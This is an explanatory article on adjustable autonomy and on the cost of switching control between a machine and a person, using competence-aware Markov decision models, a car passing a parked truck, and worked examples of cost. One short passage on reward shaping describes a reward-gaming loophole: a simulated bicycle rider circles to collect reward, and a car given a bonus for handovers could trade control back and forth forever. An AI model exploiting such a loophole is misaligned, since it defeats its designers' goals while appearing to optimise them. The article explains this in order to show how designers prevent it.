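# The cost of switching between levels of autonomy, and when a system should ask for help

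## What are levels of autonomy, and why does changing level cost anything?

Many machines that people call autonomous finish their work alone only some of the time. A robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck in a corner, or a Mars rover halts because its wheels meet too much resistance, and a person has to step in. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls these semi-autonomous systems because they can operate alone under some conditions but may need human help to reach their goals. A level of autonomy is a mode of working defined by whether a person takes control, approves, supervises, or does nothing. Each level has its costs. Switching between levels often adds a further cost, called the switching cost, which affects when a system should act alone and when it should ask for help.

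*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a paper on machines that learn how much human help each situation calls for, gives the example of a car whose lane is blocked by a parked truck. To get past, the car must drive through the oncoming lane, but from behind the truck its sensors cannot detect whether anything is coming. It can wait in case the truck moves or the traffic clears, edge out for a better view, or pass. A person sits in the driver's seat, so at every step the car's planning software must decide both which move to make and how much of the person's help to use.

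### Four levels

Basich and colleagues give the car four levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Hands over the move | Drive |
| Verified autonomy | Proposes a move and waits for an answer | Judge the move beforehand and say yes or no |
| Supervised autonomy | Makes the move straight away | Watch, ready to take over |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Makes the move straight away | Nothing |

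A level of autonomy applies to a particular action in a particular situation, so the same car might edge out on its own but ask before passing. If the person refuses a proposed move, the car stays where it is and has to choose another action. If the person overrides a move they are supervising, they finish it themselves.

Some levels of autonomy are unsuitable at certain moments. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses an earlier version of the truck problem. While the car is behind the truck, it can choose only between human control and prior approval. Once it is in the oncoming lane, it chooses between human control and supervision, because stopping there to wait for an answer is unsafe. A pass that begins with a request for approval therefore has to change level partway through. The 2022 paper dropped the approval level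 from its obstacle test because a prompt before every second-to-second decision may be impractical or even dangerous.

Current scales for AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a computer for a user) work on the same principle. The best known is probably in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before each action still has low autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the scale for sorting agents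 by risk.

The two sets of levels do not match exactly. On the Knight scale, the agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for a consequential action, whereas verified autonomy requires approval before every action. Supervised autonomy depends on the person being able to take control at any time. On the Knight scale, a collaborator, two levels below the approver, can do this, but a consultant may not be able to. The Knight scale also includes no cost for moving between its levels.

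### Where the idea comes from

Sheridan and Verplank had already drawn up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines, but having a scale does not mean the level can change during the work. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, written by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA in 1998, defined adjustable autonomy as the ability to move among many levels while the system operates. Many systems of the time offered only autonomous or manual operation, and neither suited Mars. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Earth and return, which rules out steering a rover from home on a long mission, and a crew on Mars would have little time to steer it themselves. Yet no rover of the day could carry out an order to spend ten days finding interesting samples. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe,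 recast adjustable autonomy as a problem of transferring control. A person may decide better than the machine, but interrupting people has a cost and they may not answer. The researchers ran their method for over six months in software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group.

Related work on mixed-initiative systems grew up around software interfaces. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed coupling automated services with the user's direct control, and illustrated the idea with a scheduling program called LookOut. Either the person or the system may step in under this approach, whereas in the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues, an automated planner picks the level of autonomy for both. Zilberstein notes that some semi-autonomous systems plan as though people did not exist, such as a vacuum cleaner that doesn't account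 for the possibility that its owner could carry it upstairs. Others include human help and its uncertainties in their plans, and only these systems can weigh the cost of asking for help.

### The decision model

Such planning needs a model of what each choice leads to, usually a Markov decision process. The truck example shows its parts clearly.

A *state* is a description of the situation. In the obstacle test of Basich and colleagues, it records the car's position (0 to 4), the position of any oncoming vehicle (0 to 3, or unknown), and whether that vehicle has given way. The *actions* are to wait, edge and go. A *transition probability* is the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. If the car cannot yet see the oncoming lane, edging reveals it. If it can, edging moves the car forward one position half the time and leaves it in place the other half. Each action in each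 state has a *cost*, which is 1 for any move and a very large number for a crash. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its *expected total cost* is what the car pays from now until it is past the truck, averaged over all the ways chance may fall. If the policy picks action *a* in state *s*, that total obeys

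$$V(s) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

where *C* is the cost of the step, *T* the transition probability, and *V(s′)* the expected cost from the next state onward. Suppose the car can see that the lane is clear and has one position left to cover. Going costs 1. Edging costs 1 and then, half the time, leaves the whole job still to do, so V = 1 + ½V, which gives 2.

The comparison changes when the lane is out of view. Let *p* be the chance that a vehicle occupies the space ahead, and let a crash cost 1,000 (a figure chosen only for illustration). Moving without looking costs 1 + 1,000*p* on average. Looking first costs 1 for edging forward, 1 for the move, and perhaps five steps of waiting if a vehicle is there, which averages 2 + 5*p*. Looking first has the lower average cost when *p* exceeds about one in a thousand.

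The truck problem also has a start and a finish, which makes it a *stochastic shortest path problem*, a Markov decision process in which the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, and the process ends with no further cost once the goal is reached. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis coined the name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, which also states when the problem has a sound solution. There must be at least one *proper* policy, meaning one that reaches the goal with probability one from every state, and every improper policy must have infinite cost from at least one state. Waiting forever behind a truck that never moves is improper. At 1 per step, its cost grows without limit, so it can never be the best policy.

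Levels of autonomy can break the guarantee that some policy reaches the goal. Basich and colleagues prove this with a system whose only level requires it to ask before every action. If the person always refuses, no policy reaches the goal. Adding a level such as full human control restores the guarantee, because the person can then always finish the job, though possibly at a high cost.

### Four kinds of cost

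The costs so far, time spent behind the truck and the risk of a crash, come from the *task*. They don't depend on who is driving, as long as the moves are the same.

The *cost of autonomy* is the penalty, such as lost time or energy used, that a system incurs by working at a given level. In one example from Basich and colleagues, a car that needs a remote operator's approval has to wait for an operator to become free. In another, a machine with a limited battery uses different amounts of energy at different levels because the levels need sensing of different quality.

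The *human cost* is the person's lost time, effort or stress. Supervising a left turn and making it by hand may take equally long but require different amounts of effort. In a simulated navigation task, Basich and colleagues set this cost at 10 for human control, 2 for approval, 1 for supervision and 0 for unsupervised operation. They chose these numbers for the simulation rather than measuring drivers. Each override added a cost of 10. Supervision therefore costs 1 plus 10 times the chance of an override, so if the person would take over more than nine times in ten, handing over control at the start costs less. More autonomy usually costs the person less, but a level that the person does not trust can cost more than a lower one.

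The *switching cost* is the part of a step's cost that arises only because the new level differs from the previous one. A driver who has been reading and must now steer around a truck has to work out where the car is, what the traffic is doing and why the car needs help, while a driver who was already steering knows these things. Zilberstein notes that people need time to change context, and that the time depends on what they were doing and how tired they are. Switching costs are easily mistaken for costs of the level itself, which the next step at the same level would incur again. If the car has to queue for the remote operator every time it has a question, the wait is a cost of the level, but if it queues once and the line then stays open, the wait is a switching cost.

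### One handover or five

A cost on human control, however high, cannot also account for switching, as the two schedules in the table show. Suppose a drive takes twelve steps, the person has to steer for six of them, and the car does equally well either way. Each step under human control (H) costs 10, each unsupervised step (U) costs nothing, and each change between them costs 3, which is again only an illustration.

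| Schedule | Human steps | Changes | Cost of levels | With 3 per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHHH UUUUUU | 6 | 1 | 60 | 63 |
| HH UU HH UU HH UU | 6 | 5 | 60 | 75 |

Without a switching cost, the schedules have the same total cost whatever each level costs, because each schedule spends six steps at one level and six at the other. A switching cost alone can't distinguish a drive entirely under human control from one entirely without it, because neither involves a switch, although the first takes up the person's whole trip. A model needs both costs to account for both switching and the person's time.

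Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, include a separate term for switching because they want the pattern with fewer switches when two patterns have the same amount of human control and equivalent performance. Each handover, in either direction, puts an extra mental load on the person. Scerri and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in their office assistants. An assistant that keeps asking its user, taking the decision back and postponing the meeting a little more can be worse for the team than one that plans ahead and postpones the meeting once, for longer.

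To choose a level for the car behind the truck, the planner therefore needs the car's previous level as well as the view of the road. In a Markov model, this means including the previous level in the state.

The comparison also assumes "equivalent performance". Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that switching does not alter how anyone drives, so a person who took the wheel a second ago steers as well as one who has held it for ten minutes. That assumption is generous, because Zilberstein reports from research on driving that drivers who do not scan a curve some five to eight seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough. If a handover makes the driving worse for even a few seconds, the schedule with five changes does worse on the task itself, even without a penalty for switching.

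## How is a cost that depends on the previous level written into a decision model?

A Markov decision process for the parked truck covers the road, the car's actions and what they cost, but not the person in the driver's seat. Basich and colleagues include the person by combining this *domain model* with two others. An autonomy model covers the levels and what they cost the system, and a feedback model covers the person's likely responses and what they cost the person. The combined model is called a competence-aware system. Both added models include the level of the last action, so a planner can include a cost for changing levels.

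### The autonomy model

The autonomy model consists of a set of levels, an autonomy profile κ and a cost of autonomy μ. The profile gives the levels the car may use for each action in each state. A law might rule out autonomous driving in a school zone, and a designer might forbid the car to hand control to a drowsy driver. Some restrictions are provisional. A car may at first have to ask before it edges out without a view of the lane, and later earn permission to do so unsupervised.

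The cost of autonomy, μ(s, l, a, l′), has four arguments.

| Argument | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | The present state | Behind the truck, oncoming lane out of view |
| l | The level of the last action | Unsupervised |
| a | The next action | Edge out |
| l′ | The level for that action | Verified |

In this example, μ is the cost of asking permission to edge out when the car was driving by itself a moment ago. The cost of edging out, C(s, a), is separate.

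Suppose the request goes to a remote operator. The car needs five minutes to reach one, after which the line stays open and each answer takes a minute. If a minute costs 1, μ is 6 when the previous level was unsupervised and 1 when it was already verified. The switching cost is the difference, 5. In general it is

$$\mu(s,l,a,l') - \mu(s,l',a,l')$$

or the cost of arriving at a level minus the cost of having been there already. Basich and colleagues don't split μ up in this way, but their four arguments contain everything needed to do it. Because the state and the action are among them, a designer can also make the same change of level cost more on a bend than on a straight road.

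### The feedback model

At the verified level, the person approves or disapproves by voice or by pressing a button. While the car is driving, the person can override it by braking, accelerating or steering, or can give no signal. The feedback profile, λ(s, l, a, l′), gives the probability of each signal. Basich and colleagues keep the signals simple so that the system can store them compactly and there is little doubt what a "yes" means.

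The human cost, ρ(s, l, a, l′), has the same four arguments as μ, so a switching cost can go into either function. A wait for a remote operator belongs in μ, and the effort of a driver who has to look up from a book belongs in ρ. To compare policies, the planner uses a weighted sum of the task cost, μ and ρ. A larger weight on ρ favors policies with more delay and less effort for the driver. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) allows any rule for combining the three costs. The journal version warns that its results may not hold under rules other than a weighted sum, such as one that ranks the costs in strict order of priority.

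The last component is the human transition function, τ(s, a), which gives the probability of each next state if the person takes over while the car is attempting action *a* in state *s*. τ doesn't depend on the previous level, so in this model a recent handover doesn't affect how well the person drives. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues make the same assumption. A designer could drop it by adding the previous level as a third argument to τ, which would add no states because the model already stores that level.

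### Why the previous level joins the state

Two cars might be stopped at the same place behind the same truck, one with a driver who has been steering and the other with a driver who has been reading. A model that recorded only the car's position and the view of the lane would put both cars in the same state and give them the same cost for human control, which would be wrong for at least one of them. The Markov property would fail because the cost of the step would depend on what the driver had been doing earlier, as well as on the present state and action.

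Basich and colleagues restore the property by making each state a pair (s, l), where l is the previous level, and each action a pair (a, l′). They give two reasons for storing the previous level. First, a person's feedback can depend on it, because someone who has been supervising the car may understand what it is doing and be less likely to override it. Second, a designer may want to discourage the car from going back and forth between levels by adding a small cost to every change. The first reason alone would justify storing the previous level, even if changing levels cost nothing.

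The lowest expected total cost from a pair (s, l) then obeys a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s,l)=\min_{a,\;l'\in\kappa}\Big[C(s,a)+\mu(s,l,a,l')+\rho(s,l,a,l')+\sum_{s'}\bar T(s'\mid s,l,a,l')\,V(s',l')\Big]$$

The minimum is over every action and every level that κ permits for that action, with the weights set to 1 for brevity. $\bar T$ is the transition probability after accounting for the person's response. The previous level *l* directly affects only the cost and probabilities of the coming step, because the next pair contains *l′* instead.

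Suppose a car has one position left to cover and a clear lane. Going costs 1, human control adds 10, unsupervised driving adds nothing, and a change of level adds 3. If the person has been steering, finishing under human control costs 11 and handing over to the car costs 4. If the car has been driving, it finishes for 1. The lowest cost to finish, V, is therefore 4 or 1 for the same position and road, depending on who was driving. A planner that works backwards from the goal includes the extra 3 in the cost of any earlier step that leaves the person at the wheel.

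### How much the model grows

A problem with 1,000 states, 5 actions and 4 levels grows as follows.

| | Domain model | With levels | With levels and the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Choices in each state | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Combinations of state and choice | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Each combination needs a probability for every state that might follow. The choice determines the new level, so each combination has at most 1,000 possible next states. This gives up to 80 million probabilities, compared with 5 million in the domain model. A computer can handle that many, and most of them are zero because a car can reach only a few positions in one step.

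Finding the numbers is harder. In the most general model with four levels, μ and ρ have 80,000 entries each, and λ has 80,000 probability distributions. These counts grow with the square of the number of levels, so six levels would need 180,000 entries for μ alone. If the switching cost depends only on the previous level and the new one, the designer needs 12 numbers for it, one for each ordered pair of different levels.

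### What the person's response does to the next state

The transition rule depends on the new level. Basich and colleagues write it as

$$\bar T=\begin{cases}\tau(s,a,s') & \text{no autonomy}\\ \lambda(\text{approve})\,T(s,a,s')+\lambda(\text{disapprove})\,[s=s'] & \text{verified}\\ \lambda(\text{no signal})\,T(s,a,s')+\lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{supervised, unsupervised}\end{cases}$$

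where [s = s′] is 1 if the state stays the same and 0 if it changes. Under no autonomy, the person drives, so the human transition function applies. At the verified level, approval lets the car's own transition probabilities take effect, and disapproval leaves the car where it was. Under supervision, the car's probabilities apply unless the person overrides, in which case the person's do. The journal version keeps the possibility of an override at the unsupervised level but expects it to be rarer there, or absent. The 2020 model leaves it out.

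As an invented example, suppose the car moves forward half the time when it edges by itself and nine times in ten when a person takes over. Suppose also that the person approves 80% of requests and overrides 20% of supervised moves. The car then moves forward with probability 0.9 under human control, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 under verified autonomy, and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 under supervision. Verified autonomy is slowest because a refusal uses a step without moving the car.

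A refusal leaves the car's position unchanged, but the autonomy level paired with it can still change. A car that was driving unsupervised and asks for approval moves from (s, unsupervised) to (s, verified) even if the answer is no, so a second request carries no switching cost. The model doesn't record the refusal, so if the person approves 80% of the time, each further request has the same 80% chance, and the car needs 1.25 requests on average. A real driver who has just refused a move will probably refuse it again ten seconds later. This mismatch matters less if the person is consistent, because a move that the person always refuses has an approval probability of zero and the planner won't propose it.

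Overrides cause a different problem. Suppose a supervised car starts to pass and the driver grabs the wheel. The next pair records "supervised", the level that the planner chose, although the person is now driving. If the planner then picks human control, the model adds the cost of a switch that has already happened. If it picks supervision, the model adds no switching cost, although control has to return to the car. A designer can account for part of this by adding a cost for each override to ρ, as Basich and colleagues do in their navigation test. The model could apply the correct switching cost only if the state recorded who was in control at the end of the last step.

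### Separating the switching cost from the cost of control

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues record who is in control, and they write the switching cost as a term of its own. Over a drive of N steps, the total cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[c_c(d_t)+c'(s_t,a_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\big]$$

where $d_t$ is the person or machine in control at step *t*. The environment cost, $c'$, depends on what happens on the road. The control cost, $c_c$, depends on who is in control, and the switching cost, $c_x$, on who is in control now and who was before. In the twelve-step drive described earlier, $c_c$ is 10 for the person and 0 for the car, and $c_x$ is 3 for any change.

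The switching policy in this model chooses who acts, and whoever is in control then chooses the action. Each step therefore has two layers. From the pair (s, d), the policy picks the next controller d′ and pays the control and switching costs. That controller takes action *a* with probability $p_{d'}(a\mid s)$, the environment cost falls due, and the road leads on to a new state. When all the probabilities are known, the lowest expected cost from step *t* onward is

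$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d'}\Big[c_c(d')+c_x(d',d)+\sum_a p_{d'}(a\mid s)\Big(c'(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d')\Big)\Big]$$

and zero after the last step. The previous controller has the same role here as the previous level in the competence-aware system: it affects the cost of the coming step, and d′ then replaces it. The subscript *t* is there because the drive has a fixed number of steps, so the policy can treat the same situation differently with forty steps to go and with two.

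The function μ is more general than the sum of $c_c$ and $c_x$, neither of which can depend on the state or the action. In the two-layer model, taking the wheel in the middle of a bend therefore costs as much as taking it on an empty straight. The model also cannot represent a request for approval or a supervisor who might step in, because one agent has full control at every step. Its planner cannot avoid a handover by choosing a different manoeuvre, such as waiting behind the truck because passing would require the driver's help. A competence-aware system can, because it chooses the action and the level together.

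On the other hand, the two-layer model can include any number of people and machines, each with their own way of driving, while the competence-aware system has one person and one set of transition probabilities for the machine. The two-layer model also separates a driver's choices from their results on the road. If a driver brakes on ice and the car slides, $p_{d'}$ gives the probability that the driver brakes, and *p* gives the probability that the car then slides, which is the same if the machine brakes. The human transition function τ combines the two, which is a disadvantage when a system has to learn these probabilities from experience.

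### Only round trips matter in the long run

Both models let a designer set a separate cost for each direction of switching. For example, taking the wheel might have a higher cost than giving it back. However, some of these choices do not change the best policy.

Give each level a number φ(l), and let the charge for a change be φ(l′) − φ(l). Over a run that starts from level $l_0$ and ends at level $l_N$, the charges add up to

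$$\big[\varphi(l_1)-\varphi(l_0)\big]+\big[\varphi(l_2)-\varphi(l_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\varphi(l_N)-\varphi(l_{N-1})\big]=\varphi(l_N)-\varphi(l_0)$$

The φ value of every intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the values for the first and last levels remain in the sum. If φ is 3 for human control and 0 for unsupervised driving, switching to human control costs 3 and switching back costs −3. The car could change level a hundred times at no net cost, as long as it ended at the level where it started.

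The two schedules of the twelve-step drive show that the changes of level matter. Both begin under human control (H) and end unsupervised (U), but one changes level once and the other five times, three times from H to U and twice from U to H.

| Charge for U to H | Charge for H to U | Round trip | One change | Five changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
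| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The schedule with five changes contains two extra round trips, so its total is always 2K higher, where K is the cost of one round trip. How a designer divides K between the two directions affects the totals but not the difference between them. With two levels, a designer comparing policies that share a starting level and an ending level therefore needs to estimate only K. This is useful because the full cost of an interruption to a person may be easier to measure than the separate costs of taking over and letting go.

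With more than two levels, the same holds for every loop. If two tables of charges give the same total around each loop, they differ only by some φ(l′) − φ(l). Four levels have 12 charges. A choice of φ can set three of them to zero, which leaves nine independent quantities. These include the totals around three-level loops, such as from unsupervised driving to supervision, then to human control, and straight back to unsupervised driving.

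This is a case of a known result about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help a system learn faster. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) show which rewards a designer can add to a Markov decision process without changing its best policy. Each state *s* gets a potential Φ(*s*), and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where the discount factor γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. They also show that adding rewards of any other form may lead to a worse policy unless more is known about the problem.

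The proof also works for levels of autonomy. If we add φ(l′) − φ(l) to the cost of each step in the Bellman equation and replace V(s, l) with V(s, l) − φ(l) throughout, the φ(l′) in the added term cancels the φ(l′) in the next value. The φ(l) is the same for every choice, so the lowest-cost choice doesn't change.

Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, that the potential at the end state must be zero when there is no discounting. In a competence-aware system, the car can usually reach the goal at any level, so the term φ($l_N$) can still lead it to finish at the level with the lowest φ. Subtracting that term on arrival removes this incentive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a charge of 3 now and a refund of 3 twenty steps later leave a net cost of about 0.55, so a pair of charges that should cancel becomes a small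 switching cost. For the pair to cancel under discounting, each charge has to be γφ(l′) − φ(l).

A fixed charge for every change doesn't have this form. It can alter the best policy, which is the purpose of a penalty on going back and forth. Problems arise when a round trip earns a net reward. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal without penalising it for moving away. The rider circled near the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A car could learn something similar if a designer who wants more autonomy grants a bonus of 6 whenever the person hands over to the car, but charges only 2 for the return. Each round trip then earns 4. If the steps in between cost less than that in total, the lowest-cost policy is to stay behind the truck forever, passing control back and forth.

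The sign of μ therefore matters. Both 2020 papers allow μ to be any real number, so a switch can have a negative cost, or bonus. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* still requires the combined cost of each step to be positive, so no loop can produce a net gain. The journal version requires μ and ρ to be non-negative, and Basich and colleagues note that these costs then cannot create a zero-cost loop. Little is lost by ruling out bonuses, because non-negative costs can give the same round-trip total. For example, a cost of 9 for taking the wheel and a bonus of 3 for giving it back total 6, as do permitted costs of 6 and 0.

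### Competence depends on the previous level too

Basich and colleagues define the competence of a system for an action in a given state as the cheapest level at which to perform it, assuming that the system knows exactly how the person responds:

$$\chi\big((s,l),a\big)=\arg\min_{l'}\;q^*\big((s,l),(a,l');\lambda_H\big)$$

Here $\lambda_H$ is the person's true feedback profile, and $q^*$ is the expected total cost of taking the action at level l′ now and following the best policy afterwards. These costs determine competence, so this definition doesn't need the threshold on machine performance that most definitions use. It also describes the machine and the person together. If a driver wrongly believes that a car can't pass a truck and always intervenes, the car's competence for passing is low, however well it would have done alone.

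With a switching cost, competence also depends on the previous level of autonomy. Suppose the last move of a trip costs 4 under human control and 2 under supervision, and changing levels costs 3. If the person has been steering, continuing to steer costs 4 and changing to supervision costs 2 + 3 = 5, so the car's competence for the move is "no autonomy". If the person has been supervising, continuing to supervise costs 2, and the competence is "supervised", even though the car, driver and road are the same. An engineer who wants to know whether the car can handle a manoeuvre under supervision should therefore compare levels without the switching cost, or report competence separately for each previous level.

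Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the human cost may depend on more of the past than the previous level, as when a driver tires after repeatedly taking the wheel or becomes frustrated by constant changes. They call the previous level a coarse approximation. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the state to include the condition of each human operator, such as busy or tired, and shared circumstances such as the weather. Feedback, human cost and the human transition function can all depend on this extended state.

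Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its best destination only by crossing ice. An expert operator can steer it across, but an apprentice will probably let it slide into the water, and each is on duty half the time. The original model doesn't distinguish between them, so it assumes that any operator succeeds on ice about half the time, and the robot always takes the safe route to a destination worth 10 instead of 100. The extended model sends it across the ice when the expert is on duty. But the extended model is also much larger. Four operators with three possible conditions each would turn the 4,000 pairs counted above into 324,000 states. Mahmud and colleagues also assume that the system can observe these conditions directly, which is easier for "busy" than for "tired". Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, shows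 how to extend the base model to cases where the system can observe only part of the state.

### Handovers that take time and can fail

In a competence-aware system, a new level takes effect at once, so if the planner chooses human control, the person is already in control for that action. Basich and colleagues point out that a real transfer of control can be a complex process of uncertain length, but they leave it out to focus on levels and competence.

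Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, model the transfer of control directly. Their car can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, so on longer trips the person sometimes has to take over. Each state records who is in control, and each action records who should be in control next. If the two differ, the current controller keeps driving during the attempted transfer, and a control transfer function gives the probability that the other has taken over by the next state. Distraction or lack of time can make the attempt fail, leaving the car in control when it reaches the next road.

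This changes when the car should ask. Suppose an unmapped road lies ahead, and each attempt to hand over control takes one stretch of road and independently succeeds with probability 0.8. A car that starts asking one stretch before the unmapped road has a 20% chance of entering it without a driver. Starting two stretches before reduces the chance to 4%, and three reduces it to 0.8%. A planner that treats the handover as an instant change with a fixed penalty of 3 gains nothing by starting early. A higher penalty wouldn't help, because the planner would still model the driver as taking over on time.

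The success probabilities come from a second, more detailed model of the handover from second to second. It is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the system can't observe the full state and must estimate it from noisy signals. The state includes the time remaining, the last message to the driver and the driver's condition, which the car's sensors can only partly detect. The car can send another message, usually a more insistent one, or abort. The model accounts for the annoyance that repeated messages cause. The designers solve it in advance for various situations and pass the results to the route planner, which treats the trip as a stochastic shortest path problem over a road map. Wray and colleagues tested the combined model on road data from ten cities and report benefits from the collaboration between car and driver.

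A policy is strong if it guarantees that whoever is in control can always handle the current road. Repeated requests can't provide this guarantee, since three requests that each have an 80% chance of success will still all fail once in 125 cases. The guarantee depends on the car always being able to abort safely by pulling over. A car that is already in the oncoming lane beside a parked truck has nowhere to pull over, so it would have to complete the handover before moving out. The model also allows only the person or the car to be in control, so it can't represent a driver who approves a move or supervises it.

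## How does a switching cost change the best policy?

A switching cost can lead a system to ask for approval at every step or to stop asking, depending on the costs other than switching. It also makes the best level of autonomy for the next step depend on the level used in the last one. An invented example small enough to solve by hand shows how both effects arise.

### An easy road and a hard road

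Suppose each step of a road is either easy or hard, and is the same kind as the step before it with probability *r*. The car knows which kind of step it is on and has two levels of autonomy, acting alone and asking for approval. Acting alone costs 0 on an easy step and *h* on a hard one, where *h* is the expected harm from mistakes. Asking costs *m* on any step and prevents the mistakes. A round trip from acting alone to asking and back costs *K*. Assume *m* is less than *h*, because otherwise asking would never help.

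Half the steps of a long drive are hard, since the road is as likely to turn hard as to turn easy again. A car that asks only when the road is hard therefore incurs *m* on half the steps. It also switches whenever the road changes, which happens on a fraction 1 − r of steps, and each switch is half a round trip.

| Policy | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| Never ask | h/2 |
| Always ask | m |
| Ask only when the road is hard | m/2 + (1 − r)K/2 |

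There are sixteen possible rules, because a rule picks one of two levels for each of four combinations of road and previous level. The others either settle into one of these three patterns, ask on the wrong kind of road, or switch back and forth while the road stays the same. Comparing the three costs shows that switching with the road is cheapest as long as

$$K<\frac{\min(m,\;h-m)}{1-r}$$

Take m = 2 throughout. The break-even value of *K* then depends on *h* and *r* as follows.

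| h | r | Break-even K | Best policy above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 20 | Always ask |
| 3 | 0.9 | 10 | Never ask |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4 | Always ask |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | Never ask |

Below the break-even value, the car asks on half the steps in all four cases. Above it, the car asks on every step if h = 6 and on none if h = 3. Changing levels to match the road is no longer worthwhile, so the car stays at one level. The better level is approval when *m* is less than h/2, and acting alone when *m* is more.

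A designer who raises the switching cost in the model to protect the driver from interruptions can end up causing more of them. Suppose that h = 6, r = 0.9 and the real cost of a round trip is 6. The best policy asks only on hard steps and costs 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 per step. If the designer enters 24 instead of 6, the planner asks at every step. The driver then answers twice as many requests, and the real cost rises to 2 per step. With h = 3, the same change would end the requests and raise the real cost from 1.3 to 1.5 per step.

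The small cost per change that Basich and colleagues suggest has no such effect. In the road example, any cost below the break-even value leaves the best policy unchanged and only raises the total cost. A small penalty can prevent only switches that gain very little, such as those between two levels that are almost equally good.

### The break-even length

The same condition gives a break-even length for a hard stretch of road. Switching into approval for the stretch and back again saves h − m per step, so it is worthwhile if the stretch lasts more than K/(h − m) steps. A car that is already asking faces the reverse decision on an easy stretch, where acting alone saves m per step and the break-even length is K/m.

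A stretch of road lasts 1/(1 − r) steps on average, which is 10 when r = 0.9 and 2 when r = 0.5. Switching whenever the road changes is best when the average stretch is longer than both break-even lengths. With h = 6, the break-even length is K/4 for a hard stretch and K/2 for an easy one. As K rises, easy stretches become too short to be worth a switch before hard ones do, so the car keeps asking for help during them. With h = 3, the break-even length is K for a hard stretch and K/2 for an easy one, so hard stretches become too short first and the car drives them without help.

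Persistence therefore matters as much as the switching cost. A road that changes every two steps on average has the same mix of easy and hard steps as one that changes every ten, but switching is worthwhile on it only up to a fifth of the cost. A designer who knows how often a situation calls for help, but not how long such situations last, can't tell which policy is best.

The car in this example never knows how long the current stretch will be. When r = 0.9, the expected number of hard steps left, counting the current one, is ten, however long the stretch has already lasted. The car therefore gains nothing by waiting to see whether a hard stretch continues, and it should ask on the first hard step or not at all. A car with a map could do a little better. With h = 3 and K = 3, the break-even length of a hard stretch is three steps, so the car with a map would usually drive alone through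 stretches of one or two steps, which make up 19% of hard stretches.

On a long drive, the starting level matters only briefly. If h = 6 and *K* is above 20, a car that starts out alone should drive alone until the first hard step and ask at every step from then on. If h = 3 and *K* is above 10, a car that starts out asking should stop asking for good at the first easy step. In both cases the best policy switches at most once.

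### Why looking one step ahead fails

One simple rule is to ask only when doing so lowers the cost of the next step. Suppose h = 3, m = 2 and r = 0.9, and each switch costs 1.5, so K = 3. On a hard step, asking reduces the cost by 3 − 2 = 1, but switching to approval adds 1.5. Under this rule the car therefore never asks, and its long-run cost is 1.5 per step. The best policy is to ask on every hard step, which has a long-run cost of 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 per step.

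The system incurs the switching cost once but saves 1 on every step until the road becomes easy, so it is a mistake to compare the whole cost with the benefit from a single step.

Looking two steps ahead is enough to correct the error here. If the car asks now, this step has a cost of 3.5. The next step has a cost of 2 if the road is still hard (probability 0.9), or 1.5 for switching back to acting alone if the road has become easy (probability 0.1). The expected total cost is 3.5 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 5.45. If the car acts alone for both steps, the expected total is 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7.

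A planner has to look further ahead when the switching cost is higher. At 4.5 per switch, K is 9, still below the break-even value of 10, and following the road costs 1.45 per step. But the planner has to look 15 steps ahead before asking has the lower total cost. At this switching cost, a car using the one-step rule would stay at its starting level, because 4.5 is more than it could save in one step by switching in either direction. Its cost would be 1.5 per step if it started alone and 2 if it started by asking.

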